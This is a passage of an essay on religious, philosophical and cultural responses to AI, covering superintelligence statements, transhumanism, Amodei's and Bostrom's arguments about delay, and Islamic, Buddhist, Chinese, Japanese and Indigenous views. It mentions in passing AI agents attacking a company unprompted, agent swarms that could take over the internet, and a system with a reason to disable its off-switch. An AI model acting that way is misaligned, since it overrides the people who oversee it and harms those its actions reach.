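On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released a shorter and stricter appeal. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists religious signatories including Johnnie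 Moore, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI.

The condition about control mainly responds to machine agency. But the accompanying paragraph also lists economic obsolescence, lost liberty and dignity, and threats to national security, so a signature alone does not show which of these worried a signatory. Moore's two appeals are compatible because a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence leaves America free to compete over everything else.

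Moore and Kim also signed the Rome statement, released that same week. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Rabbi David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute among the Jewish signatories. The main fears here were misuse and spiritual harm. Participants interviewed for Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) spoke of child sexual abuse, cyberattacks and damaged relationships. One called AI the greatest current threat to religious freedom.

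American religious leaders have concentrated on misuse when addressing Congress. The National Association of Evangelicals reasons in *Faith leaders oppose federal moratorium on artificial intelligence* that people can use AI for good or evil, so states should stay free to protect their citizens. When Congress considered overriding state AI laws through a defence bill, faith leaders repeated the request in a letter of 24 November 2025, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published.

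In 2023 the central committee of the World Council of Churches (WCC), a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, asked its partners to press their governments for swift regulation of AI (WCC, *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*). In August 2025, 45 church leaders and scholars whom the council brought together in South Korea called for a "spiritual revolution" against technology's part in widening the gap between rich and poor (WCC, *Faith leaders call for "spiritual revolution" to counter AI-driven global inequality*, 2025). On 25 February 2026, more than 200 people attended the council's online panel on the risks of artificial general intelligence, where experts discussed the arms race between the United States and China (WCC, *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI*, 2026).

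The council made its most specific demand in June 2026, when it signed a civil society statement asking companies and states to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026) says this includes systems that only advise a human commander, so the signatories object to this use of AI even when a person approves each strike.

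Peter Prove, who directs the council's international affairs commission, has gone further. In a LinkedIn post welcoming Leo XIV's encyclical, he wrote that developers should have built artificial general intelligence in "the equivalent of a level 4 biohazard facility". Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups* quotes the post. Laboratories of that level handle the deadliest viruses, so he fears something escaping control, whether or not it is an agent. The remark was his own, and the council has not adopted it as policy.

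These appeals have ties to the AI safety movement. The Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement and hosts the letter to Trump. Its president, Max Tegmark, was on the World Council of Churches' panel. It also supports a programme to help pastors and imams guide their communities on AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). These ties do not make the signatories insincere, since churches have often worked with secular campaigners. But when a pastor signs the same statement about superintelligence as a computer scientist, the pastor adds moral support, not separate evidence that the machine would be uncontrollable.

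## AI as the means to a transformed or perfected humanity

Most Christians expect God to defeat death at the end of history. A few religious thinkers have argued that people should use science to do part of this work themselves. They developed many of the hopes that people now attach to AI, some of them before anyone had built a computer.

### From Fedorov to Kurzweil

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian and a devout Orthodox Christian. In *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, which his followers published after his death, he called on humanity to unite in a single project of abolishing death and bringing back everyone who had ever died. He expected scientists to learn to control nature, gather the scattered particles of the dead and rebuild their bodies, and people to settle other planets to make room. Fedorov thought the living owed this to their parents, and that progress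 was unjust if it left earlier generations dead. Most later writers promise immortality only to people who are still alive when it arrives.

In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) described evolution as a movement from matter to life to thought. He argued that human minds were forming a layer of shared thought around the planet, the "noosphere", and expected it to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. He welcomed early computers as an aid to collective thinking, but he thought people could not build the Omega Point, because it had to exist already to draw evolution towards it. Biologists objected that evolution has no such direction.

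The American physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for a theory he presented as physics. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he assumed that the universe would one day collapse. He argued that intelligent life could steer the collapse to draw on ever more energy and perform infinitely many computations before the end. Its computers could then simulate everyone who had ever lived, and the simulated people would experience endless time. Four years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Tipler replied that future life would reverse the expansion, but nobody has shown how.

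In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described robots as humanity's descendants, who would take over from biological humans. People who wanted to keep up could move their minds into machines. He imagined a robot surgeon that simulates one thin layer of a patient's brain, lets the patient compare the simulation with the original, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

The gradual procedure is meant to answer the objection that a copy of someone is not that person. If a hospital scanned a woman's brain without harming her and then started the copy, she would not expect to wake up inside the computer. Replacing her brain layer by layer makes it hard to say when she dies, but it does not prove that she survives. The problem is worse for Tipler, whose simulations would start long after the originals had died.

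In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045, when people would have merged with a far greater machine intelligence. He based both dates on the exponential growth of computing power. He kept them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects the merger to expand human intelligence a millionfold. The 2029 date no longer looks extreme, since by October 2024 Dario Amodei thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. The 2045 date has much less support because it depends on microscopic robots that connect the brain to computers, and growth in computing power is not evidence that anyone can build them.

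### A church for AI and two transhumanist associations

Anthony Levandowski, who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, wanted people to worship AI itself. He registered a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. Epstein reports in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski told the American tax authority the church would focus on "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He reasoned that people would have no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. The church was supposed to make the transfer of power from humans to machines peaceful.

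Anthony Levandowski's AI church showed little sign of having a congregation. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* reports that tax records showed no activities, assets, revenue or expenses from 2015 to 2017. Levandowski drafted the bylaws in May 2017, the day after Uber threatened to dismiss him in a dispute over Google's trade secrets. He officially dissolved the church at the end of 2020, according to records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), and its $175,172 went to a civil rights fund. In late 2023 he announced that he had reopened it with "a couple thousand" followers. The Revealer found only a Reddit group with 342 members, and could not confirm that he was involved in it.

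Way of the Future is therefore better evidence of one engineer's ideas than of a movement. Its theology also has an obvious gap, because great intelligence does not make something good. Levandowski hinted that machines might treat people as pets or livestock, depending on how those people had cooperated, which is a reason to fear such machines but not to revere them.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association has a more developed theology. A group of mostly Latter-day Saints founded it in 2006, independently of their church. Latter-day Saints traditionally believe that people can become like God, and the association's members affirm that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" for achieving this, including resurrection. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder, supports their faith with what he calls the New God Argument. He argues that if humanity will survive, become superhuman and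 create many worlds like this one, then our world is unlikely to be the first of its kind, so an earlier superhumanity probably created it. He adds that beings with enormous destructive power would probably destroy themselves unless they were compassionate, so our creators are probably compassionate.

The argument begins with trust in humanity's future, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that future. The step about compassion is also weak. Rivals with terrible weapons may need compassion to survive each other, but a tyrant or machine with no rivals might last a very long time without it.

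Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association believe that God is renewing creation and that Christ calls people to take part by working against illness, hunger, injustice and death. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner had already provided a basis for this when he called the human being a "created co-creator", who depends on God for existence but has the task of helping to make the future. On this view, a therapy that slows ageing can be part of God's work, as a hospital can. The popes' complaint that transhumanists treat the body as an obstacle fits poorly with Christians who hope for the body's resurrection. A better objection is that salvation in Christian teaching means a restored relationship with God, and a person could live for a thousand years without one. Christian transhumanists can accept this objection and still want to cure ageing.

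### Amodei's case for a century of medicine in a decade

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the secular case in much more detail. He dislikes it when company leaders talk about AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he leaves mind uploading out of his forecast. His promises are still radical, but he gives reasons that others can check.

Dario Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He does not think this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could do everything at once, because cells grow at their own speed, some data do not exist, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore asks how much faster each field would move if intelligence were plentiful but these limits remained.

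Amodei estimates that AI could make biology advance at least ten times faster, delivering 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Because most such discoveries do not depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at the same time. Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, since experiments would still take time.

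He expects this to bring treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, 95 percent less cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years. He is less confident about economic growth, and describes a rate of 20 percent a year in developing countries as a dream scenario. At that rate, their economies would be about six times as large after a decade.

Some of the figures go further than his evidence. He cites a fall in cancer death rates of about 2 percent a year. At that rate, they would fall by about 87 percent in a century, and a 95 percent reduction would take nearly 150 years. He also notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But as he acknowledges, that mostly came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, which does not show that anyone can slow ageing. Drugs that lengthen the lives of rats by 25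 to 50 percent are more relevant evidence.

The CRISPR example also relies on hindsight. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and nobody could have known which would matter without testing many of them. An AI with millions of copies could propose all the tests, but laboratories would still have to run them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how quickly new treatments could reach patients. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a large study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He adds that people generally use new medicines once they exist, which makes medicine one of the more plausible exceptions to slow diffusion.

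In this forecast, AI is an agent. Amodei insists that he means a "virtual biologist" that orders materials, runs experiments and directs human staff, not a tool for analysing data. The benefits therefore depend on the same abilities that would make an uncontrolled system dangerous.

### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promises just as much from AI but denies that it is an agent. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he described AI as code that people own and control, and said it would no more come alive than a toaster. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, he wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that letting people die by holding AI back is therefore "a form of murder". He also listed existential risk among the ideas he regards as enemies.

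A regulator who holds back a drug to test it does not intend anyone's death, so "murder" is the wrong word. The deaths of patients who die waiting still matter. But if Andreessen counts deaths from delay, he also has to count deaths from releasing a dangerous system too early. He can leave these out only if AI is as docile as a toaster, which is hard to believe after OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being asked to.

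Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online movement in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its supporters see life, intelligence and markets as parts of a physical process that captures and uses ever more energy, and they want people to speed it up. The founders declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future of machines without humans could count as success. This is close to the view that an AI which ignores its operator is the next step in evolution. Even if the physics is right, it does not follow that people should help the process along, just as the universe's tendency towards disorder does not give anyone a duty to increase it.

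### Bostrom's calculation of the cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to put a number on what humanity loses by developing advanced technology late. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and made three rough estimates:

1. It contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. Advanced computers could use the energy of each star to perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
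3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds at any one time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ per second. His more cautious estimate excludes simulated minds and assumes that each star supports 10¹⁰ biological humans. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion (10¹³) fewer lives.

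Bostrom argues that avoiding self-destruction matters more than settling space quickly, even though bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a civilization loses very little by starting a few years late, but it loses everything if it destroys itself.

If the settled galaxies would support good lives for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total on average, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances of survival by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians to minimize existential risk first. Later writers have largely followed him, and according to EA Forum's *astronomical waste*, they typically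 use the phrase for the complete loss of humanity's future rather than its delay.

The same people often hold both the salvation framing and the threat framing, partly because the more good they think AI could do, the more they think humanity would lose if AI went wrong before doing it. Amodei writes that he focuses on risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. Introducing Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the economics writer Noah Smith says that he loves AI and also sees a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people within a decade or two.

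Bostrom's calculation favours safety, but not every delay makes people safer. Waiting could increase the risk if a more reckless developer took the lead, or if another catastrophe struck that AI could have prevented.

### Do possible people count?

The calculation counts it as a loss when someone who could have existed never does. It also assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value can be added together, and that a life a million years from now counts as much as one today.

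Many people reject the first assumption, because someone who is never conceived misses nothing. On a "person-affecting" view, our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom accepts that this changes the result. Under this view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of people already alive, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. Speed would also matter much more, since living people might die of old age just before a cure arrived.

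A rough calculation shows that the case for delaying AI depends heavily on whether possible people count as well as those now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If only people now alive count, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many of them as would die during it. This very generously assumes that AI would end death on the day it arrived. If possible people count as well, a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

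But leaving possible people out has strange results too. As Bostrom notes, what we do now affects who will exist later, because it changes who has children and when. If a government let industry poison the soil for centuries, the people born later would mostly owe their existence to that history, so the policy would not have made them worse off. Most of us would still condemn it. Adding up everyone's welfare, on the other hand, leads to what Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population whose lives were barely worth living could count as better than a smaller one whose members all flourished.

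Discounting future value also greatly shortens the delay that a gain in safety can justify. Bostrom is right that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting, but at a steady discount of 1 percent a year, each year of delay loses about 1 percent of the future's value. One percentage point of safety would then justify about one year of delay instead of ten million.

### Amodei's request for a slower pace

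In January 2026 Amodei published a long warning about the risks of AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to his hopeful essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) still expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he asks the industry to slow down, because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

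Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. Even if only living people count and AI would end death at once, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points. That is a tenth of 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's range for that risk. The real threshold is lower because AI would not end death immediately. Andreessen could accept this arithmetic and still oppose a delay if he thinks the risk is close to zero. He and Amodei therefore disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about how much good it could do.

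Some supporters of rapid progress now also favour pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, although Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed his full plan. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, want governments to prepare the option of slowing down before they know whether they will need it.

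On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

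In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei set out to describe a world where everything goes right, has the same gap. His case for what a safe and powerful AI could do for medicine is good, but it gives no reason to think that developers will be able to make such an AI safe.

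## Islamic, Buddhist, Chinese, Japanese and Indigenous views

Amodei wants more time so that developers can learn to control AI. Some writers in other traditions doubt that control should be the main aim, and would rather treat AI as a companion or relative. But this view is far from universal outside the West. Muslim jurists mostly treat AI as a tool, for reasons similar to the Vatican's, and some Confucian philosophers are deeply alarmed by it.

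### AI in Islamic law

Muslim jurists commonly presume that a new thing is lawful unless there is evidence against it. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, applies this presumption to developing and using AI in its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At its meeting in Doha, the academy also reviewed ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), an ethical code that 53 countries had approved in March 2025.

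In Islamic law, whether a use of AI is acceptable depends partly on the *maqasid*, the purposes of the law. The medieval theologian al-Ghazali listed five things the law protects: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. A chatbot that helps a student follow a proof serves the intellect, while one that writes all her essays may damage it. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) draws on *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, to guide how people develop and use AI.

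The purposes can conflict, and Muslims disagree about what to do when that happens. Suppose a hospital could save more lives by training an AI system on patients' records without their consent. The legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub distinguished two ways of understanding *maslaha*, the good that the law aims at. If it means welfare, the lives saved could justify using the records. If it means fulfilling duties to God and other people, the patients' privacy might rule this out whatever the benefit.

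The Quran (2:30) calls the human being a *khalifa*, which many Muslims translate as "steward". Like the Christian idea that humans are made in the image of God, stewardship makes people answerable for what they build. It also limits what they may do with their power, because a steward looks after something that belongs to someone else. *The Future and the Artificial*, an Islamic essay that the Future of Life Institute published in 2024, asks for a future in which individuals and communities can still say no to AI. This is compatible with the academy's ruling, since people may decline what the law permits.

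Scholars set a firmer limit on AI where religious authority is involved. A fatwa is a non-binding legal opinion from a qualified scholar, the mufti. According to *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, AI may help with the research but must never take over the mufti's role. If a woman with diabetes asks whether she has to fast during Ramadan, a program can find the relevant rulings in seconds. A mufti should also ask what her doctor said, and he is answerable to God for the advice. Like the Vatican's limit, this one is based on responsibility, so more accurate software would not remove it.

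### The Dajjal

Islam has its own end-times deceiver, al-Dajjal, a false messiah whom Jesus will kill at Lod, near Tel Aviv. An LSE blog post (2023) calls the digital transformation of society the "Digital Dajjal". MuslimMatters (2025) compares the Dajjal's deceptions with AI-era media, including videos that look Islamic but contain small errors that gradually make viewers question their faith.

*The Dajjal in Islamic Prophetic Tradition* describes scholars as divided over whether the Dajjal is a real being or a symbol of deception and corruption. The symbolic reading is easier to apply to AI but less informative, because it would fit almost any misleading technology.

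In the more literal *The Dajjal Will Need Artificial Intelligence*, Jordão expects the Dajjal to use AI to perform his false miracles. He is therefore less worried about AI going rogue than about a few people, or one man, using it to carry out a catastrophic plan. This threat fits the tool framing, as does the speaking image in Revelation, which serves a human ruler.

Younas (2025) argues in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* that many non-Western traditions see the arrival of a powerful being as a moral test or a renewal, not as an existential threat, and he cites the Dajjal as evidence. The Dajjal is a poor example because, in a well-known hadith (a report of Muhammad's words), nothing between the creation of Adam and the Last Hour is graver than the Dajjal. Muslims are confident that God will defeat him, but that confidence, like the evangelicals' trust in providence, does not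 rule out great harm first. Younas also says he does not want to dismiss legitimate risks from AI.

### Buddhists on selves and suffering

Buddhists deny that people have a fixed self. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nagasena asks the king whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the pole. It is none of them, and "chariot" is only a name for the parts working together. Nagasena says his own name works the same way. A Buddhist who accepts this cannot separate humans from machines by saying only humans have a soul, as a Catholic can.

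The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom thinks that no machine will become conscious any time soon, let alone enlightened. In The Good Robot's *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), he explains that "machine enlightenment" is his metaphor for perfectly good technology, an ideal to work towards even if nobody reaches it. Such technology would have to both work well and be ethical. Facial recognition, for example, can work very well and still give the state too much power over its citizens.

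Hongladarom's ethical standard is that AI should help to reduce suffering. In *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, he criticises official guidelines for listing principles without any theory of why they belong there. Thailand's guideline puts national economic competitiveness first. He proposes to start instead from the desire people everywhere share to be happy and avoid suffering, and he says nobody would have to become a Buddhist to accept this starting point.

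This gives critics of the Thai guideline good reason to ask whose suffering competitiveness would reduce. But it gives a government no way to choose when relieving one group's suffering would harm another group, for instance when robots take over dangerous factory work and the workers lose their wages. Hongladarom admits that a Buddhist code for AI would look much like the European Union's, though he would expect more emphasis on inequality.

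In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025), the American Buddhist philosopher Peter Hershock accepts that developers need to solve the technical problem of alignment, but argues that doing so would leave a larger "alignment predicament". People's values conflict, and systems that predict and shape what people want will amplify those conflicts. He is especially concerned about platforms that make money by capturing attention. Buddhists train their attention to notice a craving before acting on it, so a feed that keeps someone scrolling undermines the ability they would need to stop.

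Other Buddhists and scholars of Buddhism see AI as a possible spiritual helper. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori held that everything, including machines, has Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. A temple in China developed a robot monk called Xian'er to attract visitors. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, describes it as an *upāya*, a skilful means of teaching, that some young practitioners now treat as a *kalyāṇamitra*, a virtuous friend. She asks why anyone would swap the traditional bodhisattvas, who guide others towards awakening, for a companion that seems easier to control. Cheng (2026), in *Reconsidering Intelligence*, distinguishes both artificial and human intelligence from *prajñā*, or wisdom, so on his account a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be a wise guide.

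In *AI as a Buddhist Self-Overcoming Technique in Another Medium*, Primož Krašovec proposes that AI might get beyond the limits of the human mind where humans cannot, because it has no body and so none of the desire and attachment that come with one. That would not make AI safe, because a system without attachment in the Buddhist sense can still pursue a goal relentlessly. The system in the off-switch example felt no craving and still had a reason to disable the switch.

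### Confucian and Daoist philosophers

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, began bringing together Chinese philosophers and AI scientists in 2017 and edited a book of their essays. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* lists 17 contributors. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song tries to explain why she sees less panic about existential risk in China than in the West.

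Song mainly argues that people fear a rival intelligence because they picture humans as separate from nature and above it, and so see a more capable machine as a usurper. Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists do not treat humans as supreme. In classical Chinese thought, humans stand between heaven and earth and flourish by following the same order as everything else. Daoist stories are full of immortals who surpass ordinary people, so a superhuman machine could be one more powerful being that humans live alongside. Song adds that people learned from the *I Ching*, an ancient classic, to treat change as normal.

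This may explain why some people feel calm, but it does not show that they are safe, because something stronger can harm even a person who has never believed in human supremacy. The case for seeing AI as a threat does not assume that humans have a right to be on top. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas rests on nearly the opposite view, that humans are one species among others.

Evidence from China also weakens Song's explanation. She acknowledges that many of the philosophers are unconvinced that machines will exceed human intelligence, which would make them calm whatever they thought about nature. She also says that human-centred thinking is now common in industrialising China. According to an essay in Big Think, early practitioners of the traditions she cites often criticised machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a founding Daoist text, an old gardener carries water to his plants in a jar. A traveller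 tells him about a device that could water a hundred plots a day. The gardener replies that people who use machines end up with machine-like hearts, and that he would be ashamed to use the device.

Song's book contains sharply conflicting views. Confucian role ethics derives a person's duties from their relationships, so a daughter owes her parents more than she owes a stranger. Li Chenyang would place AI in this scheme among the "things" that people should appreciate and use, but would raise its status if it became able to make ethical decisions. Gan Chunsong fears that conscious robots would choose their own goals and use their superior abilities to protect them, which is close to Omohundro's argument. He also worries that technology will weaken the family, on which Confucian ethics depends. If society cannot avoid conscious machines, he wants them to be capable of family affection.

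Zhao Tingyang calls unlimited technological progress a dangerous gamble and wants people to stop developing any AI that could reflect on itself. Daoists also disagree with one another. Gai Fei, who writes about the Daoist religion, welcomes superintelligence because it might help people achieve immortality, and imagines a new class of "Digital Celestials". Robin Wang, a philosopher of Daoism, would accept AI only if it brought people closer to the *dao*, the way of nature, rather than alienating them from the natural world.

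Another contributor, the AI scientist Zeng Yi, wrote about building a harmonious society of humans and AI. He also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so a person can evidently hope for harmony with AI and still consider it an existential risk.

Song's remedy is self-cultivation: she argues that people will not create morally sound AI unless they first become more ethical and compassionate. Better people would probably build fewer weapons and less manipulative products. But the trainers in the coin game had no bad intentions, and their system still learned the wrong goal.

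### Does Shinto make robots welcome in Japan?

Many writers attribute Japan's interest in robots to Shinto, the country's traditional religion, whose followers honour *kami*, or spirits, in places and things as well as people. The technologist Joi Ito made this case in his 2018 essay *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly quotes Kohei Ogawa as saying that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object".

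Two studies of attitudes towards robots count against the idea that Shinto gives Japanese people a general fondness for machines. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries about their negative feelings towards robots. Americans had the least negative attitudes, and the Japanese were not especially positive. In 2009, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. In a test of automatic associations, both groups linked robots with weapons more strongly than they linked humans with weapons. Neither sample represents a whole country, and both studies were about robots and predate modern AI.

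Selma Šabanović, who studies how people interact with robots, questioned this explanation in *Inventing Japan's "Robotics Culture"* (2014). She argued that Japanese engineers and institutions have built this culture, partly by presenting new robots as a continuation of old traditions. The government also has practical reasons to promote robots, since the population is ageing and employers are short of workers. Cartoons may matter too, because generations of Japanese children have grown up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot who first appeared in 1952.

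Even the customs that seem to support the Shinto account are ambiguous. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held funerals for their broken machines at a Buddhist temple rather than a Shinto shrine. Ge and colleagues point out that NASA also held a funeral for a Mars rover, which nobody attributes to Shinto.

### Making kin with machines

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, the fullest statement of the relational framing, four Indigenous writers ask what people and the things they make owe each other (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018). They want people to treat AI with respect and reciprocity, not as a mere tool or a slave. Three of them write in turn from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota knowledge, and they all stress that they do not speak for their communities.

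Noelani Arista, the Hawaiian author, retells the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose buried body the first taro plant grew. A second child, also named Hāloa, became the ancestor of the Hawaiian people. The younger brother tends the plant, which feeds his descendants. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when they eat poi, which they make from taro. Arista suggests treating AI similarly, as something that could nourish people if they look after the relationship. She writes that people now imagine AI as a tool or slave that increases its developers' wealth and power, and that this one-sidedness also damages relations among humans.

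Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, explains that his language divides everything into animate and inanimate, but not as an English speaker would expect: a record player is animate, while a record is not. When he raised the idea of accepting AI as kin at a dinner party of mostly Native friends, most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One guest later wrote that companies had already developed AI as an exploitative technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language expert, immediately worked out which words for younger or older sibling would apply to an AI. He would accept one as kin "with a proviso", and illustrated this with the difference between a baby giraffe and his own baby grandchild.

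Pechawis fears obedient superintelligences, which would work for governments and corporations and apply the same values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. Like Leo XIV, he thinks it matters a great deal who AI is aligned with. He says he is not worried about a rogue superintelligence that destroys humanity, but both dangers could be real, since a military system could serve a government for years before the government lost control of it.

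Suzanne Kite, the Lakota author, extends the relationship with AI to the materials in computers. In Lakota thought, stones are ancestors that can speak and want to help. Computers contain mined minerals, so anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the mines. Readers who do not believe that stones speak can still accept that AI companies' duties begin long before anyone runs a model.

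Lewis and colleagues take almost exactly the opposite view to Joanna Bryson. Bryson thinks that treating robots as persons takes care away from humans, while Lewis and colleagues think that a habit of treating human-like things as slaves debases the master too. They base this on what colonisers did after declaring Indigenous people non-human. This history shows how willing people are to deny others moral status when it profits them, but not that current machines have that status. Lewis and colleagues agree that people are still far from creating conscious machines.

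### What people in different countries want

Ge and colleagues analysed answers from 348 people to test whether Chinese and American respondents want different things from AI. Each participant read about one of six imaginary systems, such as an AI that manages a home or protects wildlife, and rated how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected with it. Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI.

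| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that interacts on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The difference over control is the smallest of the main results. Cultural group accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how much people valued control, compared with 17 percent for connection. The Chinese respondents' average for control was still well above the middle of the scale, so they wanted both control and connection.

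Ge and colleagues explain the results by how people see themselves. European Americans tend to think of a person as independent of their surroundings, and Chinese people tend to think of a person as part of them. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But they did not measure religion, so the study cannot show that Confucianism or Buddhism is responsible. A simple contrast between Christian and Eastern religion also would not easily explain why African Americans, who are mostly Christian and on average more religious than white Americans, fell between the other two groups on connection. All the imaginary systems were helpful, and people might answer differently about one that had ignored an instruction to stop.

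Larger surveys also show wide differences between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 50 percent of people in the United States were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Religion does not neatly explain that gap, since more than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian and about half have no religion. In a 47-country study published the same year by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. The emerging economies included Muslim, Hindu, Christian and largely non-religious countries, which suggests that hopes of economic improvement may matter more than doctrine. None of these surveys can separate the effect of religion from the effects of income, media, government policy and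 experience with technology.

### Does treating AI as a partner make it safer?

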